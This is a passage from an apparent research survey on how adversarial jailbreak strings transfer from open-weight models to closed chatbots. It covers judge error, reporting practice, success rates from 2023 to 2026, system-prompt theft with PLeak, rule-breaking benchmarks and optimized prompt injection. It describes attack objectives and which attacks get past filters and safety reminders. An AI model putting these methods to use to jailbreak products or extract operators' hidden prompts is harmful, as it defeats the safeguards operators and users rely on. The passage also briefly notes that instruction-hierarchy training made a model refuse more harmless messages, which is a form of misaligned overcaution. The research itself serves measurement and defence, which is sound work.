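A judge's errors affect the measured rate as follows:

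measured rate = (share of real successes recognized × true rate) + (share of failures mistaken for successes × (1 − true rate))

If a judge correctly labels 90% of real successes but also labels 5% of failures as successes, it will measure a true success rate of 60% on the surrogate as 56%. If the true rate on the target is 3%, it will measure about 7.6%, and almost two thirds of the successes it counts will be false. Transfer rates are often low, so even a judge that works well on the surrogate can badly overstate them.

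Hofer and colleagues could check this because a program recorded whether the agent had carried out the attacker's action, such as sending an email. The model that scored attacks during their TAP searches never missed a real success. But only 52.3% of the attacks it rated successful on the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B had really worked, and on GPT-5, where successes were rarer, only 29.4% had. They based their published success rates on the program's record.

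A judge's error rates can also vary with the target and the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on each, but the expected measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of error on the two systems. Chouldechova and colleagues also suggest that gibberish strings may confuse a model into rambling replies that judges mistake for harmful ones, which would inflate the measured rate for GCG strings relative to readable prompts.

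A judge trained to spot harmful content can't detect violations of most house rules. To check the refund rule, researchers have to search the reply for "We'll refund you in full" or give the judge the shop's system prompt. The search works if the attacker wanted that exact wording, but it misses a promise to "send all your money back".

### Selecting strings that already work

A string may fail on the target because the optimization didn't produce a working attack in the first place. Hofer and colleagues therefore tested transfer only with strings that had worked at least once on the surrogate. The 4% rate in the 500-pair experiment is calculated from those strings alone, which suits a researcher who wants to know what carries over between models. It can mislead someone who wants to know how likely an attack is to succeed from start to finish, since the 12 successes are only 2.4% of the 500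 pairs.

A string that worked once on the surrogate doesn't always work there again. Hofer and colleagues' selected strings, each optimized for a single task, succeeded in 61.3% of repeated runs on the surrogate itself. A rate on another model should be set against that figure and not against 100%. (Preselection also explains why Dziemian and colleagues found much higher success rates when they reran attacks that had already beaten some model than in the competition as a whole.)

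Researchers can also select among optimization runs. These start from different random choices and may produce strings of very different quality. When Meade and colleagues repeated one of Zou and colleagues' experiments on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the best of three strings succeeded on 59.7% of new requests, and the three averaged 38.0%. Zou and colleagues had reported 84% for their string. That test involved only one model, but the same choice affects transfer rates. For strings optimized on Vicuna alone, Zou and colleagues report the better of two on each closed model.

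### Closed products as measuring instruments

A researcher who tests a string on an open-weight model can keep the exact weights so that anyone can repeat the test years later, but a provider can change a closed product at any time. Zou and colleagues gave dated versions for OpenAI's models, such as gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, but only product names for Claude 2 and PaLM-2. If another team gets a different transfer rate on "Claude 2", it can't tell whether the difference came from its strings or from a change to the product.

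Zou and colleagues sent preliminary results to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before they published. This responsible disclosure makes later tests with the same strings hard to interpret, because a provider may have blocked those strings or trained its model to resist them. A published string may then stop working even though a newly optimized one would still succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues describe the general problem that once a test has entered a system's training data, repeating it on the new version no longer measures the same thing.

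A system may also have defenses around the model. Luo and Han divide a defended system into six stages. Besides the model's training, it may include a filter on incoming messages, software that rewrites the message or adds a safety instruction, an intervention while the model generates its reply, a second model that revises the reply, and a filter on outgoing text. An observer can't tell from a refusal in the chat window which stage produced it. The shop's model may even have promised the refund before the outgoing filter replaced its reply.

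A failed transfer shows only that something in the product stopped the string. A success is more informative, because the string must have got past every active layer. The ambiguity is worst for claims about robustness, because a product with a good filter can have a transfer rate of zero even if the string would work every time on the model alone. Another business could deploy the same model without the filter.

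Meade and colleagues said they concentrated on 13 open models and left GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to an appendix because closed models might be patched silently and their filters and system prompts are unknown. Open models can also have different setups, but the differences are visible. In the paper's tests, Llama 2 had a system message with instructions to avoid harmful, unethical and illegal content, Vicuna's merely described the assistant as helpful, detailed and polite, and Gemma had none. Part of any gap between these models could come from the system message and not the weights. The drawback is that rates on open models don't measure how often an attack would work on a commercial product.

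### What a paper has to report

Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code. For another researcher to compare a transfer rate with their own, a paper has to give at least the following:

- the surrogate and the target, with the target's dated version, the date of the test, whether the researchers used the app or the programming interface, and any system prompt or filters they know of;
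- the number of optimization runs, the number of strings, and how the researchers chose the strings, especially if they used results from the target to do so;
- the tasks, and which of them played a part in the optimization;
- the number of replies per string and task, the sampling settings, and whether the rate counts single attempts, the best string or any success on a task;
- the success rate without a string, with the same number of tries;
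- the success rate of the same strings when rerun on the surrogate;
- the judge, with its error rates measured separately on each model's replies.

Publishing the outcome of every attempt, with and without an attack string, helps even more. Readers can then calculate the rate that answers their own question, which they usually can't do from a single percentage.

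## Transfer against refusal training, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, strings computed on small open-weight models got harmful answers from several well-known commercial chatbots. Papers published in 2026 still report success rates of 80% to 99% on GPT-3.5 for the best such strings, but the rates on newer closed models are usually far lower. That could mean newer models are harder to attack in general, or only that this one method works less well on them.

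### The first results, from 2023

Zou and colleagues computed three GCG strings. Two came from separate runs on a smaller and a larger version of Vicuna, and the third from a run that added two versions of Guanaco. Each run used 25 harmful requests. The researchers then tested the three strings, and a fourth that joined them end to end, on 388 new requests. All five closed models date from 2023, so the results are not estimates for current products.

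| What the researchers sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The request, plus "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The better of two Vicuna strings | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| The Vicuna and Guanaco string | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of the four strings | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

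("Claude 1" was the version that Anthropic's programming interface called claude-instant-1.)

The paper's headline figures are the kind shown in the bottom row. The two rows above it apply to an attacker with one string and one try, and no rate there reaches 50%. Even so, the strings clearly had an effect. On GPT-3.5, a single string raised success from 1.8% to as much as 47.4%. Repeating the plain request would have changed little, because the researchers set the GPT and Claude models to give their most probable reply.

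The paper's text gives slightly different figures for the GPT models. One passage gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, while the introduction gives "up to 84%" for the two together. These discrepancies don't change the overall finding, but someone comparing a later result with "the 2023 rate" on GPT-4 could find figures anywhere from 29.1% to 53.6%.

On its own, the joined string succeeded on 79.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, far more than any of its parts, but on only 24.2% of requests to GPT-4. Zou and colleagues found that GPT-4 more often failed to understand the longer input and asked the user to clarify.

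Claude 2 resisted almost all of the attacks. The paper prints a harmful answer from Claude 2, but the researchers got it only after drawing the model into a word game that replaced key terms in the request. On GPT-3.5, one of the researchers raised the success rate to nearly 100% by spending up to 30 seconds rewording each failed request. In both cases a person adapted the attack to the target model, so neither result is pure transfer.

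The strings also worked on open-weight models that were not used to optimize them, with success close to 100% on several. Pythia-12B was one of these, but it complied nearly as often when the researchers just told it to start with "Sure, here's", so an optimized string added almost nothing for that model.

### Open-weight models that resisted

In 2024, Meade and colleagues tested whether the result held for a wider range of models. They used the same combinations of surrogates as the 2023 paper, computed three strings for each combination and tried them on 13 open-weight models. Their main test reused the 25 requests on which the strings had been optimized, which should have made success easier.

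Strings from two of the three combinations transferred somewhat to MPT-7B-Chat, and strings from Vicuna alone transferred somewhat to Guanaco-7B. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and one version of Starling-7B, the average gain over the plain request was zero.

The developers of Llama 2, Gemma and Starling had used preference training, which teaches a model to favour the kinds of reply that people rated higher. The developers of most of the other models had only fine-tuned them to copy example replies. Meade and colleagues therefore optimized strings on the preference-trained models to see whether strings from one resistant model would work on another. The strings did not transfer between these models. Those from the smaller Llama 2 chat model failed on the larger one, and vice versa.

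Transfer was poor partly because the search often failed on the surrogate itself. Three strings optimized on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised the rate of harmful answers from that same model by only 4 percentage points on average, although the researchers had allowed each search up to 24 hours. Several optimizers published since then do much better on Llama 2, so some of these failures may be due to GCG rather than to transfer.

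*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* refutes a narrower claim than its title may suggest, namely that ordinary GCG reliably produces strings that work across models. Meade and colleagues call the method reliable if most runs give a good string, and transfer consistent if strings from one set of surrogates work on most other models. Neither condition held in their tests.

Meade and colleagues do not rule out transfer to preference-trained models. They reproduced some of the 2023 results, including transfer to GPT-3.5, which is preference-trained, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. The two papers seem to conflict partly because they make different kinds of claim. Zou and colleagues list Llama-2-Chat among the models that their string got to produce harmful content, and a single harmful answer is enough to make that true. Meade and colleagues report an average over strings and requests,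 which was zero for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

The 2023 finding about GPT-3.5 still stands, but Meade and colleagues' failure to find reliable transfer means it can't be generalized to all closed models. An attacker targeting one product needs only one string that works on it, but the claim that open-weight models give outsiders a way into every closed model depends on reliable transfer.

### Tests published in 2026

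Luo and Han made the fullest recent comparison, running the same attacks on several models with the same 100 requests and judge. Their GCG attack used five strings, two taken from the code Zou and colleagues had published, one computed on Vicuna-7B and two on Llama-2-7B. With one try per string, at least one of the five worked on 98.3% of requests to GPT-3.5, 12.7% to GPT-4o and 1.3% to Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025.

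Five tries with the plain request had a success rate of 46% on GPT-3.5, 7% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude Sonnet 4. The strings therefore added about 52, 6 and 0 percentage points respectively. The differences on the two newer models are too small to support strong conclusions. Luo and Han's judge agreed with their own labels on 82% of a sample of replies from undefended models, which deliberately included doubtful cases.

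Luo and Han found that strings from three methods related to GCG also transferred poorly. The methods were I-GCG, an improved version of GCG; a model trained on successful GCG strings; and Don't Say No (DSN), which also tries to suppress refusals. With 15 tries per request, these strings succeeded on 8% to 16% of requests to GPT-4o, compared with 7% for plain requests, and on 2% to 5% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 5%.

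*TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) changed the loss to deal with replies that begin with the target opening and then refuse or turn harmless. With a new string computed for each request, the method succeeded on every request to Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 54% for GCG. The transfer test was harder because it used one universal string, optimized on Vicuna-7B. That string succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 8% to GPT-4 Turbo, 6% to Gemini 1.5 Flash and 4% to Gemini 2 Flash. Even these low figures may overstate the string's effect, because the test included the 25 requests used to optimize it and the paper gives no success rate for requests sent without it.

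The best recent result on a model newer than GPT-3.5 comes from Rajput and Subramanyam (2026), in *SALSA*. They trained a small generator on 1,686 GCG strings that other researchers had computed on Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, then used it to generate similar ones. They report success on 99% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 45% to GPT-4o, more than double the rate of the best method they compared it with.

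The 45% rate depends heavily on N, because Rajput and Subramanyam draw N strings for each request and count a success if any of them works. If N were 100 and every string had the same independent chance of success, a chance of 0.6% per string would produce 45%. At that rate, an attacker who can send a hundred messages unnoticed is a real threat, but one who gets only two or three tries is a minor one. Repetition alone probably doesn't explain the whole result, however. In Luo and Han's tests, which used a different set of requests, 80 tries with the plain request got harmful answers from GPT-4o for only 11% of requests.

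The table below lists the main results. The papers used different requests, judges and numbers of tries, so rates are directly comparable only within a row or between rows from the same paper.

| Strings and source | What counts as success | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 family | Other closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, Zou and colleagues | Any of 4 strings works | 86.6% | GPT-4: 46.9% | Claude 2: 2.1% |
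| GCG, Xu and colleagues | 1 string works | 30% | GPT-4 Turbo: 0% | Gemini 2 Flash: 0% |
| TAO-Attack, Xu and colleagues | 1 string works | 82% | GPT-4 Turbo: 8% | Gemini 2 Flash: 4% |
| GCG, Luo and Han | Any of 5 strings works | 98.3% | GPT-4o: 12.7% | Claude Sonnet 4: 1.3% |
| No string, Luo and Han | Any of 5 plain tries works | 46% | GPT-4o: 7% | Claude Sonnet 4: 5% |
| SALSA, Rajput and Subramanyam | Any of N strings works | 99% | GPT-4o: 45% | Not tested |

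GPT-3.5 has the highest rate in every row. It is a poor guide to current models, since nearly half of the plain requests in Luo and Han's test also succeeded on it within five tries. A paper can accurately report success against commercial models even if most of that success was on GPT-3.5. The GPT-3.5 column also shows that much of the apparent progress since 2023 comes from how successes are counted. A single GCG string scored 30% in Xu and colleagues' test, close to the 34.3% for the better of two Vicuna strings in 2023.

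An improvement to GCG does not necessarily improve transfer. Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SlotGCG*, tested 50 requests on Llama-2-7B-Chat and found that the end of the request, where GCG puts its string, was never the best position. Spreading the tokens over better positions raised success by 14% on average across the methods and models they tested. But choosing those positions requires the model's internal attention values, and the 14% gain does not measure transfer to closed models.

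### Models released in 2026

Luo and Han also ran a smaller test on two newer-generation models, with 200 requests from a different collection. DSN strings computed on Vicuna and Llama 2 succeeded on 2% of requests to GPT-5.4-mini and 28.5% of requests to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They didn't test the requests without the strings, so it's hard to tell how much of the 28.5% is due to the strings and how much to requests the model would have answered anyway.

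Both are small, inexpensive models, tested with reasoning turned off. Luo and Han left out the strongest commercial models, partly because of the cost and partly because attacks almost never succeeded on them in trial runs. This is understandable, since a study of defences needs working attacks to measure how well a defence stops them. But when researchers choose targets that attacks can still break, the average success rate in the literature overstates how well the attacks do against the best models, and the failures appear as a sentence in a limitations section, without numbers.

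### An old method and the best available one

The evidence that GCG strings do worse on many newer models is fairly good. Luo and Han held the strings, requests, judge and number of tries constant and found that the success rate fell from 98.3% on GPT-3.5 to 12.7% on GPT-4o. The three closed models in that comparison differ in many ways besides age, but results from OpenAI's models alone also show a decline. One GCG string succeeded on about a third of requests to the original GPT-4 in 2023, and on none of those to GPT-4 Turbo in Xu and colleagues' test.

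Success rates fell unevenly, however, and a model's release date isn't enough to predict how well it will resist these attacks. In the 2023 experiment, any-of-four success was 47.9% on Claude 1 but already only 2.1% on Claude 2. Three years later, the DSN strings did better on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite than they had on GPT-4o.

Calling the method fixed is also a problem, because most of these strings come from Vicuna and Llama 2, so the surrogates date from 2023 even when the targets are newer. Strings might fail on a new model because it is more robust, or because it no longer resembles the surrogate. Results for SALSA hint at the second explanation. Its training strings came from newer surrogates, whereas Rajput and Subramanyam computed the GCG strings they compared it with on Llama-2-13B-Chat. SALSA did much better on GPT-4o, but it also makes its strings differently, so the comparison can't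 separate the effect of newer surrogates from the effect of the different method.

Whether the best available attack has weakened is a different matter, and here the record looks much less reassuring. Luo and Han tested several other attacks that an outsider can send to a closed model as they stand or with a few automatic rewrites:

| Attack in Luo and Han | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
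|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSN strings | 13% | 2% | 2% | 28.5% |
| Handwritten template with an optimized string | 9% | 44% | 74% | 96% |
| Request hidden in a harmless-looking task | 98% | 60% | 7.5% | 99.5% |
| Request rewritten by a language model | 87% | 12% | 52% | 92% |

(The first two columns use the original 100 requests and the last two use the newer 200. On the original requests, the first two attacks had 15 tries each, the third had 36 and the fourth had 80. With 80 tries, plain requests succeeded on 11% for GPT-4o and 9% for Claude Sonnet 4.)

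At least one attack succeeded on more than half of the requests to each model, but it wasn't always the same attack. The disguised request succeeded almost every time against GPT-4o but mostly failed against GPT-5.4-mini, while the template succeeded on 9% of requests to GPT-4o and 74% of requests to GPT-5.4-mini. The two attacks therefore rank the models in opposite orders, and neither alone measures robustness in general.

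Only the template attack is close to transfer in the sense used here. Andriushchenko and colleagues had published both the template and its optimized string, and Luo and Han sent them to the new models without recomputing anything. The attack's 74% and 96% are therefore high transfer rates for models released in 2026. But Luo and Han didn't test the template without the string, so their results don't show whether the string contributes anything. The prose around it may account for most of the attack's success.

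The low success rates for pure strings are therefore weak evidence of safety. They indicate that one kind of attack, mostly computed on old surrogates, is now much less effective against many newer models. For the strongest commercial models, the near-zero results in trial runs suggest that attacks collected from public code now mostly fail, but an attacker who tailors an attack to the target may do better.

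### Why the strings stopped working

The most direct evidence is for preference training, and all of it comes from open-weight models. In the most telling experiment, Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B to copy replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat. Without an attack, the copy gave harmful answers to an average of 0.2% of unsafe instructions across five collections, and the original gave none. But GCG found strings that broke the copy within a few steps, while the original took much longer and was harder to break. Learning to imitate refusals was evidently not enough to make the model robust.

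Other fine-tuned models, particularly Koala-7B and Saferpaca-7B, were also easier to attack by transfer. The system message may have helped some models resist, but it can't account for the whole pattern. Llama 2, Starling and OpenChat all ran with the same instruction to avoid harmful content, and OpenChat resisted the transferred strings without any preference training for safety. However, the researchers had trained the Llama 2 copy with that same message, and it was still easy to jailbreak, while Gemma resisted without a system message.

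The presence of preference training doesn't explain the decline in transfer among closed models, because GPT-3.5 had it and the attacks still worked. There must be another difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which could be more or better preference training, or a different kind of safety training.

One possible explanation is adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks so that it learns to refuse them. This plausibly works, since Qi and colleagues found that training a model to recover after beginning a harmful response often made it more resistant to attacks. But none of the transfer studies compares two versions of a closed model that differ only in adversarial training, so the case for this explanation rests on what developers could have done.

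It seems unlikely that the low success rates are mainly due to developers blocking the particular strings that researchers published or disclosed to them. If providers had blocked only those strings, freshly computed ones should still work. But Xu and colleagues had a 0% success rate on GPT-4 Turbo with a GCG string of their own. On GPT-4o, the I-GCG strings that Luo and Han computed for each request succeeded 8% of the time, no better than their set of five GCG strings, two of which had been public since 2023. Training on the published strings might still have taught a model to refuse requests containing gibberish in general, but that would be adversarial training rather than blocking individual strings.

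Filters alone could produce the decline. Luo and Han placed a filter that rejects improbable text in front of GPT-3.5, and the success rate of DSN strings fell from 94% to 2%. The handwritten template with its optimized string succeeded on every request with or without the filter, presumably because the long stretch of ordinary prose made the whole message look normal enough. A hidden filter would therefore produce roughly the results seen on Claude Sonnet 4, where pure strings failed and the template succeeded on 44% of requests. A model that had learned to ignore gibberish would produce the same pattern, so outsiders can't tell the two apart from these results.

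The improbability filter lowered the measured quality of answers to ordinary requests by 8.9% on average, because it also rejects some legitimate messages. This gives providers a reason not to use it in such a simple form. Jeong and colleagues report that their scattered tokens kept a success rate 42% higher than earlier methods when filters screened the input. Luo and Han note that providers may apply stricter filters to accounts that have repeatedly broken the rules, so a researcher who sends thousands of attacks from one account may be measuring a better-defended product than the one a new customer uses.

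A few added sentences can have almost as large an effect as a filter. When Luo and Han wrapped each message to GPT-3.5 in a reminder to answer responsibly, the success of DSN strings fell from 94% to 3%. On Vicuna, one of the models the strings came from, it fell only from 93% to 59%. The reminder had almost no effect on the disguised and rewritten requests on either model. Transferred strings may therefore fail for a reason that has little to do with training, because any unfamiliar safety text around the request can break them. Outsiders usually can't see what text a provider adds, so this explanation is as hard to rule out as a hidden filter.

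Some newer models also reason before they answer, which might help them notice that a request is harmful even if a string has pushed them towards complying. Luo and Han turned reasoning off, and the strings still failed on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.4-mini, so reasoning isn't necessary for a low success rate. It may still add protection. The 4.0% that Tan and colleagues measured for GCG on GPT-OSS-20B, which does reason, is consistent with this, but they optimized directly on the model and had no version without reasoning to compare it with. Sending the same strings to one closed model with reasoning on and then off would be an easy way to test this.

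## Transfer against an operator's system prompt

To make the online shop's assistant promise a refund, a string has to override one line of a system prompt that the attacker usually can't read. It doesn't have to overcome refusal training, because the promise is harmless in itself.

### Optimizing against a prompt the attacker can't see

In the loss that GCG minimizes, the system prompt is a fixed input that the attacker knows. To attack the shop, the attacker can write one plausible system prompt and optimize against it, or write many and add up the losses on the surrogate:

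loss(string) = Σ over stand-in system prompts [ −log p(forbidden sentence | stand-in prompt, string) ]

This is the same sum used to optimize a universal string, but taken over system prompts instead of requests, so it favours strings that work under many wordings of the rule.

The string still has to work with an unfamiliar system prompt and an unfamiliar model at once. If it works with half of all unfamiliar shop prompts on the surrogate, and one in ten of those successes carries over to the closed model, the attacker can expect it to work about 5% of the time.

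Operators' rules also differ from product to product. A string that extracts refund promises is useless for making an airline assistant discuss the weather against its rules, so the success rate against one rule may poorly predict success against another. But getting the assistant to reveal its system prompt is the same goal for every product.

### Stealing system prompts with PLeak

Hui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *PLEAK*, pursued that goal against real products on Poe, a platform hosting chat applications built on various companies' models. Many developers treat their system prompts as trade secrets, and 55% of the 7,165 Poe applications the researchers counted kept theirs confidential.

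The PLeak attack needs a surrogate model, which the paper calls a shadow model, and a small set of stand-in system prompts, 16 by default. The target output for each stand-in is the stand-in itself. A single query must therefore make the model output 16 different texts, which it can only do by making the model copy whatever came before the query.

Getting a whole prompt copied word for word is a hard target to start from, since the prompts in one of the collections average 77 tokens. PLeak therefore works in steps. It first optimizes the query to make the surrogate repeat only the first 30 tokens or so of each stand-in. When no further swap lowers the loss, it keeps the query and extends the target to the first 60 tokens, and so on until the target covers the full prompts. At each step the loss is

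loss(query, t) = −Σ over stand-in prompts [ (1/t) × log p(first t tokens of that prompt | that prompt, query) ]

Dividing by t gives an average per token. The steps help because a model that has begun to copy a text tends to continue, much as a reply that opens affirmatively tends to go on to answer. Within each step, the search resembles GCG. Computing a query took about two hours on one data-centre GPU.

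For the test on Poe, Hui and colleagues computed four queries on Llama 2 and sent them to 50 applications. They chose applications with public system prompts so they could check the results. A program compared the replies and kept the longest passage that any two had in common, because text that appears in two replies probably comes from the system prompt. They also added handwritten text to the queries, meant to get the copied text past filters on the application's output.

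| Queries sent to the 50 applications | Full prompt somewhere in the result | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, Perez and Ribeiro | 16% | 2% |
| Handwritten, Zhang and Ippolito | 24% | 20% |
| GCG, adapted to leak prompts | 10% | 8% |
| AutoDAN, adapted to leak prompts | 26% | 18% |
| PLeak, one query | 60% | 42% |
| PLeak, four queries combined | 72% | 68% |

(AutoDAN is a jailbreaking method that evolves readable prompts.)

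The attack recovered an exact copy of the system prompt from 34 of 50 live applications, but this is hard to read as a rate of transfer to closed models because the researchers didn't know which model each application used. According to Poe, it could be ChatGPT, Google's PaLM 2 or Llama 2, so some of the 50 may have run on the surrogate itself.

The optimization may also explain less of PLeak's success than the table suggests. Hui and colleagues estimate that the handwritten addition raised the share of results containing the full prompt by about 50 percentage points, and they describe using it only for PLeak. Without it, PLeak's 72% might have been about 22%, close to the 24% for the better set of handwritten queries. The optimization clearly mattered in simulated applications, where the queries had no such addition and the surrogate and target were the same model. In those tests, PLeak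 extracted the full prompt from Llama 2 in 92.7% of cases on a set of financial prompts, while no other method exceeded 11.3%.

It is also unclear how many of the 50 applications had been told to keep their system prompts secret, since a developer who publishes a prompt has little reason to include that instruction. The researchers say PLeak does equally well on private prompts, but they checked this only on an application of their own. A more direct test used simulated applications whose system prompts included an instruction to ignore attempts at leaking. PLeak still recovered 90.6% of the prompts, compared with 24.4% for the best of the other methods. According to the paper, the instruction had little effect on PLeak because the model copied it out along with the rest of the prompt. Putting the system prompt in quotation marks was a better defense, cutting PLeak's rate to 48.5%.

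### Carrying a query to another model and another prompt

PLeak's queries transferred very well between open-weight models. Those computed on Llama 2 recovered the exact prompt in 90.3% of cases on GPT-J, 93.3% on Falcon and 100% on OPT. Across all twelve source-target pairings of these four models, the reply contained the full prompt in 63.4% to 100% of cases, far above most transfer rates for attacks on refusals.

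However, the queries had few defenses to overcome. GPT-J and OPT are base models, not trained to refuse requests or to prioritize some instructions over others, and the paper describes an application as joining the system prompt and the query into one text. The results are good evidence that a trigger for copying transfers between models, but weak evidence that a string can make another model disobey instructions.

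The same experiments measure how much a bad guess at the system prompt reduces the attack's success. Queries optimized on prompts for classifying financial news recovered 99.3% of a set of prompts for classifying film reviews. Both sets consist of an instruction followed by worked examples. Queries optimized on short questions about social situations recovered only 23.3% of the film-review prompts.

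Changing the model and the prompts together could reduce prompt recovery much more than changing the model alone. Queries computed on Falcon recovered 80.7% of one collection's prompts from GPT-J when the stand-in prompts came from that same collection, and 39.2% when they came from a different one. Llama 2 was a better surrogate, and its queries still averaged 89.2% after both changes. An attacker can reduce the risk of such a drop by using more stand-in prompts. On Llama 2, increasing the number from two to eight raised the share of replies containing the full prompt from 64.1% to 99.2%.

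Handwritten queries did best against Vicuna, the one model in the simulated tests that Hui and colleagues describe as trained on users' conversations. One handwritten set recovered 52.6% of the film-review prompts from Vicuna exactly, compared with 69.6% for PLeak. The researchers' explanation is that Vicuna can follow a request to reveal its prompt, whereas a base model may just continue the text. Current products follow requests far better than models of that period, so optimized queries could have a smaller advantage over handwritten ones today. Developers have also trained many of these products to give some instructions priority over others, which could weaken both kinds of query.

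### Rules with a program as judge

Prompt theft is a special case, because every product has a system prompt to steal. More often, a developer makes up a rule and the model has to follow it. *Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?* (Mu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) covers this case with RuLES, a benchmark of 14 scenarios and 19 rules. Nine rules are prohibitions, such as not revealing a secret key, and ten are duties, such as giving a set reply when the user says a certain word. A few lines of code check whether the model broke a rule, which avoids the errors of using a model as judge. The check for prohibitions looks for the exact text, so a model that reveals the password "Open Sesame" in lower case passes.

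Mu and colleagues used GCG to compute one string per rule on each of three open-weight models. They changed the secret at every step of the search, so that the string had to work for secrets it had not seen. They then added the strings to plain requests to break the rule:

| Share of tests in which the model kept the rule | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions, plain request | 69.6% | 38.5% | 40.7% |
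| Prohibitions, with the string | 17.0% | 14.1% | 19.3% |
| Duties, plain request | 60.7% | 14.7% | 20.7% |
| Duties, with the string | 38.7% | 10.7% | 15.3% |

Optimization therefore works against house rules when the attacker has the weights, though two of the three models broke most of the rules without an attack string. It had less effect on duties, perhaps partly because the models were already failing most of them.

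None of these figures is a transfer rate, because Mu and colleagues tested each string on the model they had optimized it against and sent none to closed models. They tested GPT-4, Claude and Gemini only on written cases, some from their own attempts to trick models and some that GPT-4 had reworded. The strongest version of GPT-4 failed 93 of the 1,695 cases. That high score by itself shows only that GPT-4 resisted most of these fairly simple attempts, and the researchers expected stronger attacks to find many more failures.

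### Direct injection with a surrogate

In *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sent optimized prompts to a closed model. They started with attacks from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players try to override each other's system prompts. They cut the attacks into beginnings, middles and ends, recombined the pieces, and ran 20,000 combinations of attack and task on the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each run, they recorded whether the attack worked and the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. They then trained a small classifier on these records to give each prompt an energy score, where a low score means the attack is likely to succeed.

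The optimizer takes one of the recombined attacks as a seed and changes it a token at a time. BERT, an older language model that fills in blanks, proposes a replacement that fits the context, which keeps the prompt readable. The optimizer accepts the replacement with probability

min(1, e^(old energy − new energy) × p(old token) ÷ p(new token))

where p is the probability BERT gives each token in that position. If BERT finds the two tokens equally likely, a swap that lowers the energy always stays, and one that raises it by 1 stays 37% of the time. Accepting some bad swaps helps the search get out of dead ends. The target model plays no part until the prompt is finished, so this is transfer in the strict sense.

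The tasks resemble the refund case. In one, the assistant must not reveal a secret key. In another, it plays a chatbot from 1950 that must not discuss later events, and the attacker asks for the date of the first moon landing. In a third, it must not reveal a user's private details. In the fourth, the attacker wants a false statement about an invented country, and in the fifth, an unwanted sentence in an email.

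| Success rate over the five tasks | Qwen2.5-7B (surrogate) | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks written by experts | 73.4% | 59.2% | 33.3% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| Seeds before optimization | 58.0% | 60.6% | 44.4% | 37.0% | 23.2% |
| Seeds after optimization | 71.6% | 64.8% | 44.0% | 44.4% | 23.2% |
| GCG strings | 58.7% | 20.7% | 6.7% | 5.6% | 0.7% |

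The paper's headline rate of 49.6% is the average of the third row, including the surrogate. Without the surrogate, the average is 44.1%, compared with 41.3% for the unoptimized seeds. On GPT-4o-mini, the only closed model, the optimization added nothing. When Li and colleagues used Llama 3.1 as the surrogate instead, the rate on GPT-4o-mini was slightly lower, at 21.6%. So the 23.2% mostly measures how well recombined human attacks work on that model. Some of those successes may have needed no attack, because the comparison didn't include plain requests, and a model might give the date of the moon landing to anyone who asks.

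On two other tasks that were not used to build the attack, the optimized prompts succeeded in 33.8% of cases on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 20.0% for the seeds. The gain looks real, but it comes from only two tasks. The experts' attacks succeeded in 0.0% of cases on the first five tasks and 31.7% on these two, which suggests that the choice of rule can matter more than the choice of method.

The GCG row is the closest these studies come to a direct answer. Li and colleagues computed 30 strings for each task on Qwen2.5. If each string was tried once, the 0.7% success rate is one success in 150 attempts. But they optimized on only one surrogate model, and using several might have worked better. The target, GPT-4o-mini, is also a small model from 2024, so the result may not hold for larger or newer models.

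### Training models to rank instructions

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, describe how they carried out instruction-hierarchy training at OpenAI, with two kinds of training example.

The first kind of training data teaches the model to follow lower-ranked instructions that are consistent with the operator's. The researchers take a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish", split it into parts, place the parts at different ranks, and train the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. The second kind covers instructions that conflict with the operator's. A language model writes a system prompt with a rule, such as never giving legal advice, and then writes user messages meant to get around it. The researchers train the model to answer as if it had never seen the conflicting message, or to refuse if that leaves nothing to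 answer.

They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a version fine-tuned without them. The examples improved robustness on every main test, by up to 63% for attempts to extract the system prompt. Robustness also improved by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training data. Merely describing the ranking in the system prompt helped much less. However, the model trained on the examples also became more likely to refuse harmless messages that resembled attacks.

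The evaluation included no strings optimized on another model. People wrote many of the test attacks, including those from Tensor Trust and a password-extraction game, and a language model generated others. Wallace and colleagues expected their models to remain vulnerable to "powerful adversarial attacks" and planned to train against them more explicitly.

It is unclear how this training would affect an unreadable string. The conflicting messages in the training data contain instructions the model can recognize, while a GCG string may contain none. But a model that has learned to answer as if certain text were absent might well treat gibberish the same way. OpenAI had published the method before it released GPT-4o-mini, so the 0.7% for GCG strings on that model could partly reflect such training. Li and colleagues had no version of the model without this training for comparison.

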